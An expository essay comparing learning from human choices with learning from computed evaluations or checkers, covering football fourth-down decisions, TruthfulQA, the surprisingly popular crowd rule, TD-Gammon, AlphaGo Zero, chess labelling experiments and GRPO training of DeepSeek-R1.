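A team in American football has four attempts, called downs, to advance ten yards. On the fourth, it usually kicks, either for a field goal worth three points or to push the opponent further back with a punt. It can also "go for it" and try to gain the remaining yards, but if it fails, the opponent gets the ball where the play ended.

In *Do Firms Maximize?*, Romer (2005) used play-by-play records of 732 professional football games from 1998 to 2000 to estimate the value of each option on fourth down. He first estimated the value of having the ball at every point on the field. Each situation's value is the net points scored before the next situation plus the next situation's value, counted as negative if the other team has the ball. He used only first quarters, when a point matters about equally whichever team is ahead. Teams went for it on fourth down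 so rarely that he had to estimate their chances of success from third-down plays.

His clearest example is a fourth down two yards from the opponent's goal line. A field goal is almost certain, and a touchdown, worth about seven points, succeeds about three times in seven. The two options therefore bring the same three points on average, but they leave the opponent in different places. After any score the opponent receives a kickoff, which is worth about 0.6 points to it. A field goal is therefore worth 2.4 points on balance and a touchdown about 6.4. A failed attempt leaves the opponent pinned against its own goal line, which is worth about 1.5 points to the team that failed. Going for it is then worth

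3/7 × 6.4 + 4/7 × 1.5 ≈ 3.6 points

against 2.4 for the kick. A chance of about 18% would be enough to break even. Romer estimates that going for it raises the probability of winning by about three percentage points. In all nine cases in his data, the team kicked.

This error, unlike those in backgammon openings, was too large to blame on faint evidence alone, so coaches may also have been pursuing something other than victory. Romer, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do football coaches maximize returns?* (2006), suggests that they care about the chance of winning while the game is still going on, and dislike a drop in it more than they like an equal rise. Kicking keeps a team in contention for longer. Coaches may also fear for their jobs, since more than a fifth of them lost or left theirs each year. People tend to blame the coach for a failed gamble but the players for a defeat after a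 routine kick. Either motive would push every coach towards kicking, so a model trained on their decisions would learn to kick too.

Publishing the calculation did not quickly change what coaches did. *What was lost?*, a later analysis, reports no known evidence that coaches changed their decisions after Romer's paper appeared in a journal in 2006. *Revisiting Romer* (Goff and Locke, 2019) generally confirmed his findings using data from games played from 2002 to 2013.

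Critics questioned the calculation. Aaron Schatz, a football analyst whom Scientific American interviewed, argued that defences would adapt if teams gambled more often. The records were also crude because they rounded the distance a team still needed to whole yards, whereas a coach can see whether it is an inch or a yard (*Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation*, 2023). A 2020 study by Michael Lopez accounted for this and still found coaches too cautious, but less so than earlier estimates had suggested.

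The most thorough reply, *Analytics, have some humility* (Brill, Yurko and Wyner, 2023), concerns the precision of the estimates. Models of winning chances have only a few thousand results to learn from, because all the plays in a game share one result. Brill, Yurko and Wyner refitted the model to 101 random resamples of football's recent history, a method called bootstrapping, and counted how often the refitted models recommended the same decision.

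In a 2023 game, the New England Patriots trailed by four points and faced a fourth down with three yards to gain, 17 yards from the end zone. A well-known public model strongly recommended going for it, estimating an advantage of 3.6 percentage points over a field goal. Brill and colleagues' model put the advantage at 1.1 points, with a 90% interval from −4 to +5, and a field goal came out ahead in 44% of the refitted models. Brill and colleagues also estimated that coaches in such a position would kick 85% of the time. That choice differs from the model's recommendation, but the estimated advantage is too uncertain for the difference to be evidence of a mistake.

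Across all fourth downs from 2018 to 2022, Brill and colleagues were confident about the best decision in 48% of cases, meaning that at least 83% of the refitted models agreed, and uncertain in 27%. Among the confident cases, coaches made the right choice 91% of the time when they should have kicked, but only 49% when they should have gone for it. If coaches were just careless, the two figures should be closer together. Romer's main conclusion therefore still holds, although it applies to fewer plays than some analysts had claimed. Brill and colleagues also answer Schatz by noting that teams now go for it more often and their success rate hasn't declined.

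Bootstrapping measures only the error from limited data. It can't detect a fault shared by all the refitted models, such as the missing inches or the play the coach had in mind, so these figures understate the true uncertainty.

### Popular falsehoods in language models

People also repeat false claims in writing, and a language model trained to predict that writing learns to repeat them. In 2021 Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception or superstition, such as what happens if you break a mirror. They used the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that a model gives because such answers are common in its training text. The best model they tested answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same kind, whereas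 larger models do better on most tests. This result is consistent with imitation, because a larger model predicts its training text more accurately, including the errors. However, the test was designed to be hard for these models, since the researchers used wrong answers from GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, to help select the questions.

The high human score also shows that what people write differs from what they would answer if asked carefully. A myth may appear on many web pages because it makes a good story, while people who know better seldom write about it. Its frequency in the text then overstates how many people believe it.

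Training on human feedback reduced the problem. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 did only slightly better on TruthfulQA than its predecessor when it had learned only to predict text, but much better after training on human feedback. Scores on the original multiple-choice version are now hard to interpret. The questions and answers have been public since 2021, so later models may have seen them. In 2025 Turner and Kurzeja also showed that simple rules could pick the correct option almost 80% of the time without reading the question, and the test's makers issued a revised version. A current model's high score on the original is therefore weak evidence that it has stopped repeating popular falsehoods in general, and new questions would test this better.

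### When disagreement shows a mistake

A move can differ from a stronger player's choice without being an error. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, matched at most about half of professionals' moves. Gavin, a blogger, treated these disagreements as errors and inferred that the best humans must choose badly at least half the time. He also argued that experts in more complex fields must do at least as badly, because Go is an unusually good environment for learning.

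The inference fails if several moves are equally good. Two perfect players who each choose at random between two equally good moves will match half the time without making a mistake. The opening 3-2 in backgammon is a nearly exact example. In Keith's survey of mostly advanced and expert players, 52% chose one play and 41% another, and his rollouts put the two at +0.0052 and +0.0053. A program that always chose the second would disagree with 59% of the players, almost none of whom lost anything significant by their choice.

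Another weakness of the AlphaGo Zero figure is that it measures how often the network alone matches moves, and the network's first choice is not always the best move either. Gavin concedes in the comments that players may have goals besides winning, and that his argument wrongly treats a game as a set of independent moves.

The average loss is a better measure of error than the rate of disagreement:

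loss(s) = max Q(s,a) − Σ h(a|s) · Q(s,a)

This is the value of the best action minus the average value of the actions people take. In the earlier three-move chess position it is 0.58 − 0.494, or 0.086. For the opening 3-2 it is about 0.0004 points over the three most popular plays, despite the disagreement. In the 1988 position the experts agreed, but their choice lost nearly 0.1 points, about 250 times as much. In Shin and colleagues' results for Go, only about 40% of professional moves matched KataGo's first choice, so Gavin's rule would count the other 60% as errors. But the quality of those other moves rose after 2016, which a count of mismatches would miss.

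A measured loss shows that the human consensus is wrong only if the loss is larger than the checker's own error and the checker scores what people were trying to achieve. The loss wasn't larger than the error for the Patriots or for the first rollouts of the 2-1 slot. A reader of Gavin's post observed that AlphaGo made very conservative moves when ahead because it maximised its chance of winning, not its margin. Someone who plays for enjoyment may reasonably choose differently.

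The players' skill matters too, as it did for the risky chess sacrifice. Keith warns that a rollout shows only which play does best when the computer plays itself. He quotes the former world champion Paul Magriel, who advised beginners to gain some experience before slotting with 2-1 because the slot leads to more difficult games. For a beginner, the split could be the better play even if the program is right about experts.

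### Correcting a majority without a checker

Many questions have no rollout or engine to settle them, but asking people one more question can sometimes reveal that the majority is wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask each person to answer and to predict how others will answer. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

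When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city in that state. The capital is Harrisburg, and the minority who know this expect most others to get it wrong. The people who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them. The average prediction of the yes vote is therefore too high, and "no" gets more votes than predicted. A rule that picks the answer that does better than predicted would choose "no", which is correct.

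Prelec and colleagues compare this with a question the majority gets right, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. In an idealised model of both questions, voters know how likely people would be to say yes if the correct answer were yes and if it were no, but they don't know which answer is correct. Each voter treats their own opinion as evidence and reasons correctly from it. The last two rows show the average of the predictions from both groups of voters.

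| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of yes | 7/12 | 1/3 |
| Chance of a yes vote if yes is true | 20/21 | 2/3 |
| Chance of a yes vote if no is true | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Actual share of yes votes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer, which is correct | no | yes |

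The votes and confidence are identical in the two columns, but the correct answers differ. So no method that uses only votes and confidence can get both questions right, even if the voters are perfectly rational. The same limit applies to a network trained to imitate human choices. However accurately it learns how often people choose each answer, those frequencies alone aren't enough to determine whether the majority is mistaken.

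In tests with 490 questions, the rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The questions covered state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists judged from photographs, and the prices of artworks. Errors fell most on state capitals, by 48%, but only by 14% on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted a nearly even split and the rule could rarely overturn the majority. On the 290 questions that also measured confidence, the rule made 24% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. It also made 22% fewer errors than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, but that difference could have been due to chance.

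The art prices show how voting can make a shared bias worse. Professionals know that most works sell for less than $30,000, so each leans towards a low price for an unfamiliar piece. The vote counts this same background knowledge once for each person. The average professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

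The rule can't supply knowledge that the group lacks. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the answer that best fits the available evidence may still be wrong if that evidence is misleading. People can also manipulate the result by submitting false predictions, although a suitable scoring scheme can discourage this. The rule also needs predictions, which game records and most written text don't contain, so engineers can't apply it to existing human choices without collecting predictions from people.

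Choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted would probably have failed in the 1988 backgammon final. If no good player would have considered TD-Gammon's move, there was no informed minority to make it surprisingly popular. The method looks more promising for fourth downs, because a coach who favours going for it knows that most others would kick and could say so in a survey.

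## Human moves against computed evaluations in board games

Comparing experts' choices with a program's can reveal the experts' mistakes, but not how much those mistakes weaken a system that learns from them. To measure that, researchers can train one system on human moves and another on computed results, and have the two play each other. Tesauro did this in backgammon and DeepMind did it in Go, although in both cases the systems differed in more than the source of their labels. A chess experiment by Ruoss and colleagues helps to interpret the results, because all its labels come from one engine and only their form varies.

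### Expert moves and self-play in backgammon

Tesauro wrote two neural-network programs for backgammon, Neurogammon and TD-Gammon. In both, the network scores every legal move after each roll of the dice, and the program plays the one with the best score. Neurogammon's network learned to score moves from recorded expert games, and the program won the backgammon championship at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. TD-Gammon learned by playing against itself, and its rollouts later changed how experts play some openings.

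*Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (Tesauro, 1992) describes a network trained on expert moves. Training compared the expert's move with each other legal move and adjusted the network until the expert's move scored higher. Scores learned this way rank the moves but don't necessarily correspond to a chance of winning.

TD-Gammon's score is an estimate of the result. Let Yₜ be the network's estimate, at step t of a game, of White's chance of winning. Nobody knows the true chance in the middle of a game, so there is no correct answer to learn from. The temporal-difference method uses the network's own next estimate instead, which has the benefit of one more roll and one more move. If the estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.55 after a move, the earlier one was probably a little low. After each step, the method changes the network's weights, w, which are the adjustable numbers that determine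 its output:

wₜ₊₁ − wₜ = α · (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) · Σ λ^(t−k) · ∇Yₖ

The sum runs over all positions k from the start of the game to the current one. The gradient ∇Yₖ is the change in the weights that raises the estimate for position k fastest. The constant α sets the size of the step, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the correction reaches earlier positions. Tesauro used α = 0.1 and λ = 0.7. At the end of the game, the actual result (1 if White won, 0 if Black won) replaces the next estimate.

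Suppose White wins a game in which the last three estimates were 0.50, 0.55 and 0.70. The table shows the total correction to each estimate, before multiplying by α and without accounting for the small changes in the weights along the way.

| Estimate | λ = 0 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

When λ = 1, every estimate moves towards the final result, but when λ = 0, each moves only towards the next estimate, so it takes many games before a result affects the estimates for opening positions.

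There were good reasons to expect this to fail. The weights were random at first, so both sides moved at random and games lasted hundreds or thousands of steps, compared with 50 or 60 in normal play. The network might also have settled into a poor strategy that worked against itself.

Tesauro then trained identical networks by each method, giving them only the raw position of the checkers. The expert-trained network learned from just over 15,000 positions and the best self-taught one from 200,000 games. Each played 10,000 games against Gammontool, a Sun Microsystems program that human beginners beat about 40% of the time and experts about 75%. The self-taught network won 66.2% and the expert-trained network 59.4%. When they played each other, the self-taught network won 55% of 10,000 games.

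Neurogammon had an advantage that neither of these networks had. Its input also included features, quantities calculated by hand-written formulas that encode important expert concepts. It won 65% against Gammontool and split 10,000 games evenly with the self-taught network, which had no features. Tesauro, in the conference version of *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, reports what happened when he gave Neurogammon's features to a self-taught network as well. After more than 300,000 games, this network won nearly 60% of its games against Neurogammon. Together, the results against Gammontool form a rough two-by-two experiment:

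| Training | Raw board only | With Neurogammon's features |
|---|---|---|
| Expert moves | 59.4% | 65% |
| Self-play | 66.2% | 73% |

Switching from expert moves to self-play added about seven or eight percentage points, and including the features added about six or seven. So human knowledge still helped the self-taught player when it was used to describe the board rather than to supply moves to copy. These gains are approximate because the network in the bottom right had twice as many hidden units as the other self-taught network and trained for longer.

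The feature-equipped network became TD-Gammon 1.0. In 1991 it lost 13 points over 51 games against three top players, about a quarter of a point per game. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against Robertie by a single point. Chance alone could have moved that total by about nine points, given the standard deviation of roughly 1.4 points per game mentioned earlier. Robertie thought the program was within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best human players and would be the favourite in a long session because it never got tired. By then it had trained for much longer and been given a short search, so its final strength didn't come from self-play alone.

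On 500 test positions, the expert-trained network agreed with the expert more often than the self-taught network did, yet it lost the match between them. Tesauro suggests that copying led it into positions it couldn't handle. It had learned from its teacher to build blockades, which led to long, complicated struggles that it misjudged. The self-taught network preferred to run and attack, and its training games had prepared it for the positions that follow. This resembles compounding error, except that the trouble could start with a correct copy of a good move. Self-play also leaves a network unprepared for styles it never plays, as opponents of later Go programs discovered.

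The comparison doesn't show that expert moves are a poor signal in general, because the self-taught network saw far more positions. Its 200,000 games contain at least ten million, hundreds of times more than the expert labelled. The larger expert-trained networks also showed signs of overfitting, as they began to memorise their examples. But each game supplies very little information. Tesauro counts one bit for the winner, or two if double wins are included. A choice among 20 legal moves carries at most 4.3 bits. The 15,000 expert choices therefore carry up to 65,000 bits, and the 200,000 games carry between 200,000 and 400,000. By this rough count, the self-taught network had only three to six times as much information.

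The bearoff, a simpler part of backgammon, offers a fairer test because the right answers are known. Both players are removing their last checkers and can no longer hit each other, so a computer can calculate the exact chances of winning. Tesauro trained networks for this phase either on about 1,700 expert choices or by self-play, and tested them on 210 positions with a unique best move. The larger self-taught networks only matched the expert-trained ones, whereas self-play did better in the full game. Good bearoff play mostly follows a simple rule, to take off as many checkers as possible, so an expert makes few mistakes for an imitator to copy.

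The self-taught networks' estimates of the chance of winning were typically off by about 10 percentage points, although the best move is often better than the alternatives by one point or less. The networks could still choose well because most of the error was the same for every move from a given position, so it cancelled out when moves were compared. In an example from the paper, two moves win with probabilities 0.846 and 0.840. A network that estimates these as 0.842 and 0.843 is very accurate but picks the wrong move. Estimates of 0.719 and 0.621 are far less accurate, yet they lead to the right move because they rank the two correctly. A checker's average error is therefore a poor guide to how well a system can learn to act from that checker.

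### How AlphaGo Zero learned

TD-Gammon's network learned to predict results, and the program used those predictions to choose moves. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) also learned to predict the moves themselves. It started from random play and used no human games. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, one network takes the current position and the seven before it, and produces two outputs. The first is a probability p for each move, and the second is a value v between −1, a certain loss, and 1, a certain win. Training repeats four steps:

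1. Search. From the current position the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each follows promising moves until it reaches a position that the search hasn't examined yet. The network evaluates that position, and the program averages the value into its estimate Q for every move on the path.
2. Play. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program picks each move with a probability proportional to the number of simulations that tried it. After that it always plays the most visited move. At the end, the rules determine the winner, z.
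3. Train. The network learns to predict both the search's choices and the winner.
4. Test. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55%.

In the search, each simulation takes the move with the highest sum of Q, its average value so far, and a bonus:

U = c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

P is the probability the network assigned to the move, and c is a constant. The bonus makes the search try moves with high P first. It shrinks as a move gets more visits, so the search eventually concentrates on the moves with the best values. P could also come from a network trained on human moves, as it did in the earliest AlphaGo.

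The training loss for one position is

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + c′ · ‖θ‖²

Here π(a) is the share of the search's visits that went to move a, at the setting used early in the game. The last term penalizes large weights θ. The middle term is the cross-entropy used in ordinary imitation, with the search's shares π in place of the human frequencies h. AlphaGo Zero's policy therefore also learns by imitation, but from its own search instead of human players.

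The three-move chess position from earlier shows how this leads to improvement. Suppose the network's probabilities for A, B and C match the human frequencies, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the search correctly values the moves at 0.50, 0.58 and 0.20. With these values rescaled to run from −1 to 1 and c set to 1, the bonus formula spreads 1,600 visits roughly as follows.

| | A | B | C | Chance of winning if sampled |
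|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network before training | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.494 |
| Share of search visits | 9% | 91% | 0.3% | 0.572 |

A network that learns to match the second row gives B a probability of 0.91, and the next search starts from that value. A network trained on human moves would still give B a probability of 0.30, however long it trained.

The result that an imitator can only match the average of its demonstrators still applies within each round of AlphaGo Zero's training. The network improves from round to round because its demonstrator is the current network plus a search, which plays better than the network alone. Once the network has caught up, adding a search to the improved network produces a stronger demonstrator. The rules of the game keep this loop from merely reinforcing the network's own judgments, because they determine the result of every finished game and the network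 is trained to predict those results.

The search also has to try a good move before the network can learn it. If the network gives a move almost no probability, the bonus is tiny and the search may never examine the move. Silver and colleagues therefore replaced a quarter of P with random noise at the start of each search, which makes the search more likely to try moves the network rated low while still letting it reject the bad ones.

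Later programs kept the main parts of this method. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a system that runs on eight graphics processors and trains its network on the search's policy and the game's result, weighted equally. The network predicts separate probabilities for a win, draw and loss because draws are common in chess. The training loss also includes small terms for predicting the next policy and the remaining length of the game.

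### The same Go network trained on human games

To compare self-play with human data, Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same 20-block design on amateur games from the Go server KGS. Its policy learned to predict the move the person played, and its value learned to predict the winner of the game. They then rated players built from both networks.

The human-trained player was better at first, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. After three days, the human-trained network was still better at predicting professionals' moves.

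| Tested on professional games | Human-trained network | Self-taught network |
|---|---|---|
| Professional's move was the network's top choice | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 |

The errors in Silver and colleagues' table show that the self-taught network predicted the winner better than the human-trained one, although they write the opposite. They may have meant the early stages of training. Giving both players an even chance in every position would produce an error of 0.25 on this scale. The human-trained network's error was about 17% lower than that, and the self-taught network's was 29% lower, even though it was trained without human games.

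As in backgammon, the network that predicted experts' moves better was the weaker player. But the source of the moves wasn't the only difference between the two Go networks:

- The games in the human data were by amateurs, so the experiment says little about what a network could learn from professionals.
- The self-taught network learned a full distribution over moves, while the human-trained one learned a single move for each position.
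- The self-taught network had 4.9 million games, and new ones kept arriving. The human collection was fixed.
- The human-trained network gave the value error only a hundredth of the weight, because it would otherwise have memorised the results of its games. The self-taught network gave the two errors equal weight.

The reduced weight could matter a great deal, since the search uses the network's values to choose between moves. The same problem limits models of winning chances in football, where all the plays in a game share one result. Self-play avoids it by producing more games, but this takes a lot of computation, because the program examined about 1,600 positions for every move in 4.9 million games.

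### The matches against AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master

After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Zero ran on 4 of Google's specialised chips, while AlphaGo Lee ran on 48. AlphaGo Lee had also learned from self-play, although the match is often taken as a defeat of human data by self-play. Its policy network was trained first on human moves and then through self-play, and its value network learned from the results of AlphaGo's own games.

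AlphaGo Lee also had an older network design. Silver and colleagues measured the effect of the design separately by training four networks on the same self-play games. Using a residual network, a newer type, added over 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. The final, larger AlphaGo Zero, which trained for 40 days, was rated 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee. Gains from separate tests don't add up exactly, but the better design could account for most of that difference.

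AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it had the same network design, learning algorithm and type of search as AlphaGo Zero. Master had beaten the strongest professionals 60–0 online. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11, close to the 87% win rate expected from ratings of 5,185 for Zero and 4,858 for Master.

This match doesn't isolate the effect of human data either. Master started from a network trained on human games, but it also took hand-made features as input and evaluated positions partly with rollouts, quick simulated games whose moves followed hand-written patterns. Any of these could have made it weaker. In backgammon, adding hand-made features made a self-taught network stronger, so it isn't obvious whether Master's features helped or hurt. To isolate the effect of the human games, DeepMind would have had to train a second Master from random weights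 and leave everything else unchanged. Master does show that a program can start with human moves and still reach superhuman play if enough self-play follows.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people know about Go, but in a different order. Human beginners learn early about ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, while AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. After 47 hours, the corner sequence it played most often was the 3-3 invasion, and later it more often played a variation that professionals had not known. Because AlphaGo Zero learned independently of people, its agreement with them is some evidence that the shared moves are good.

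### The form of the label in chess

In both the backgammon and the Go experiments, the human label was a single chosen move, while self-play also produced values or a distribution over moves. Ruoss and colleagues varied only the form of the label, using ChessBench, their collection of positions from Lichess games, labelled by Stockfish. Of their 9-million-parameter networks, one learned the winning chance after each legal move (action values), one learned the winning chance of each position (state values), and one learned only Stockfish's best move. The state-value network evaluates the position after each legal move and picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off.

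The table shows results when all three networks learned from the same million games. A puzzle counts as solved only if the network finds every move of the solution. The rank correlation measures how closely the network's ordering of all legal moves matches Stockfish's, from 0 for no relation to 1 for an identical order.

| Type of label | Training labels | Puzzles solved | Stockfish's best move found | Rank correlation |
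|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | 1.6 billion | 83.3% | 63.0% | 0.259 |
| State values | 55 million | 77.5% | 58.5% | 0.215 |
| Best moves | 55 million | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0.116 |

The lower two rows are the fairest comparison, because those networks had equal numbers of labels. The state-value network found Stockfish's best move only slightly more often, but its puzzle accuracy was 12 percentage points higher and its Elo rating was 257 points higher. When Ruoss and colleagues equalised the number of labels for all three networks, both value-trained players led by about 250 Elo points.

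Their explanation, that a best-move label discards information, fits the last column. The network trained on best moves learned much less about how the remaining moves compare, and that knowledge helps a player avoid serious mistakes when it misses the best move. But the amount of information in a label can't be the whole explanation. The networks sorted winning chances into 32 bands, so a state value carries at most 5 bits, barely more than the 4.9 bits that a choice among 30 legal moves can carry. The state-value player may have gained more from evaluating every option before it moved.

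Ruoss and colleagues suggest that a full distribution over moves would close most of the gap. This is untested, but programs that learn from self-play provide some indirect evidence. Their policies learn from the search's whole distribution of visits, and each network can play either by taking the policy's top move or by evaluating every option. The first two rows below come from a tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues and the last two from Monroe and colleagues, so ratings can only be safely compared within a row.

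| Network, without search | Policy's top move | Best value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 215 |
| Leela, 2024 release | 2292 | 2418 | 126 |
| Leela, newer transformer design | 2374 | 2466 | 92 |
| Leela, older convolutional design | 2096 | 2168 | 72 |

Evaluating every move was better each time, even though the policies had learned from full distributions. If the same holds for Stockfish's labels, a full distribution would narrow the 250-point gap without closing it. Judging by the AlphaZero figure, the extra evaluations might also account for more than the one-third of the gap estimated earlier from the last two networks. These are rough guides, because a visit count differs from an engine's evaluation of a move, and the value half of each network learned from different labels.

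The form of the label mattered more than how long Stockfish spent computing it. Giving Stockfish half a second per label instead of 50 milliseconds barely changed puzzle accuracy, which was 83.3% with the longer time and 84.0% with the shorter. A network this small probably can't reproduce the finer distinctions that a longer search reveals.

Computed values also leave out useful information. Ruoss and colleagues recorded every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, so a mate in three moves and a mate in five had the same label. In won positions, their model sometimes switched back and forth between winning plans and occasionally failed to win. They fixed this by using Stockfish to choose the move whenever the top five moves all scored above 99%.

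Human players also influenced ChessBench, because its positions came from their games. The researchers normally counted each distinct position once. When they instead sampled positions in proportion to how often people had reached them, puzzle accuracy fell from 83.3% to 49.9%, although Stockfish still supplied the labels. Common openings took up much more of the training, so the network saw less variety. Training on human records requires choosing which positions to use as well as whose moves to copy, and in this test the choice of positions made a bigger difference than the form of the label.

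### Newer work with human and engine labels

The closest recent work to a direct comparison is the study by Monroe and colleagues, which used the same network design for Maia-3, trained on human moves, and for a network trained on Leela's searches. The design improved on earlier results for both, so the same kind of network can learn from either signal. But the study doesn't report a playing strength for Maia-3, so it doesn't show how much weaker a network is when trained on human labels. The Leela network is also larger, with 191 million parameters to Maia-3's 79 million.

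In early experiments, Monroe and colleagues trained networks on self-play games from two different kinds of Leela network, and the students reached almost the same strength. They conclude that the teacher's strength matters far more than the type of network behind its search. This suggests that human moves are a weaker signal mainly because people play worse than engines, not because their choices are harder for a network to learn from. Researchers could check this by training identical networks on the same positions, one with human moves and the other with an engine's moves, and playing them against each other.

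*Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) adds information to an engine's move labels by combining Stockfish's best move with the moves and positions predicted to follow. The obvious way of training on these longer labels failed. The network couldn't predict the future positions, and training it to do so made it worse at choosing its next move. The paper instead uses a diffusion model, which starts with a rough guess at the whole sequence and refines it over several rounds, so the predicted future can influence the choice of the first move.

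Even when a search is excellent, a network trained to imitate it can also play worse than the search does. AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search, but its network alone was rated only 3,055. Part of this 2,130-point gap is due to longer searches in the rating games than in training. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) identifies 8,648 chess puzzles in which Leela's network appears to find the solution through internal look-ahead, but learned habits then override it and the network ranks another move higher. In the paper's recreation of the kind of search that produced the training labels, the top move was the solution over 99% of the time, so the errors probably came from the network's imitation of the search rather than from the search itself.

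*Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) gives two reasons to expect such failures in a network that will play without search. First, how often a search visits a move is only a noisy guide to whether it is the best move for a player who can't search. Second, the training positions come from games played with search, while the network on its own makes more mistakes and reaches different positions. This is the old problem of compounding error, with an engine as the demonstrator. The paper's remedy is to train the network further on the results of games it plays against itself without search, so that it learns from positions it actually reaches and its moves are scored by the rules of chess.

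## Demonstrations and verifiable rewards in language models

A large language model first learns by imitation. In pretraining, the longest stage of its training, it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of web pages, books and code, mostly written by people. Engineers then improve this base model with the same two signals that programmers used to train backgammon and Go systems. They can give it example answers to copy, or let it write its own answers and have a program check them. Many recent models have had both kinds of training, and researchers disagree about what each contributes.

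### Copying example answers

In supervised fine-tuning, each training example is a question x with a written answer. The model handles the answer as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and learns to predict each one from the question and the tokens before it. The loss for one answer is

L = − Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the token at position t. This is the cross-entropy of ordinary imitation, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. Examples for mathematics often include the working, which engineers call a chain of thought.

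Training on demonstrations weights every token equally, so in a 500-token solution the decisive number counts no more than the word "therefore". The model gets no credit for a correct solution that differs from the example. During training it only continues the example's text, so its errors can compound when it later continues its own.

### Rewarding answers that pass a check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs only questions that a program can mark. In mathematics the program compares the final answer with the known one, and in coding it runs tests. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, has the model write several answers to the same question. The program gives each answer a reward r, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. GRPO then calculates each answer's advantage, a measure of how much better it did than the rest of its group:

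Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two of eight answers pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each passing answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each failing answer has an advantage of −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. The update makes every token in the passing answers more likely and every token in the failing answers less likely, in proportion to these advantages. If only one answer passes, its advantage is +2.65, so the update reinforces a passing answer more strongly when few others pass. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the model, and it can penalize the model for drifting from a reference policy.

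Every token in an answer receives the same advantage. Training therefore makes a mistaken step more likely if the answer passes the check anyway, much as a bad move can look good when the player wins the game.

If all eight answers fail or all eight pass, each reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. The table shows how often a group contains at least one pass.

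| Chance that one answer passes | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 81% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because two Go programs that place stones at random still finish the game, and one of them wins under the rules, so even the first games provide a training signal. A language model can't start this way because random tokens practically never form a correct solution. It has to learn enough from human text to succeed occasionally before it can learn anything from a checker.

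### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, describes the best-known attempt to skip the example answers. The researchers applied GRPO directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and named the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. At each of 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the model had separated its reasoning from its answer in the required format.

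On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the model's average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The answers grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens as the model increasingly checked its steps and tried alternatives, although nobody had fine-tuned it on examples of this. The higher limit on answer length is a simpler explanation for part of the improvement, because both accuracy and length jumped when the researchers doubled that limit at step 8,200.

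R1-Zero still relied heavily on imitation. Its base model was trained on large amounts of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages in its training data contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek-AI says this exposure let the base model produce plausible solutions from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones. The starting score of 15.6% supports this. If every question had that success rate, about 93% of groups of 16 answers would contain at least one correct answer.

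R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the second model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers began with supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand demonstrations of readable, conversational reasoning. They then used reinforcement learning, a second round of supervised fine-tuning and a second round of reinforcement learning. The table gives scores after each stage, with R1-Zero for comparison.

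| Test | R1-Zero | First demonstrations | First reinforcement learning | Second demonstrations | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Chinese school olympiad 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
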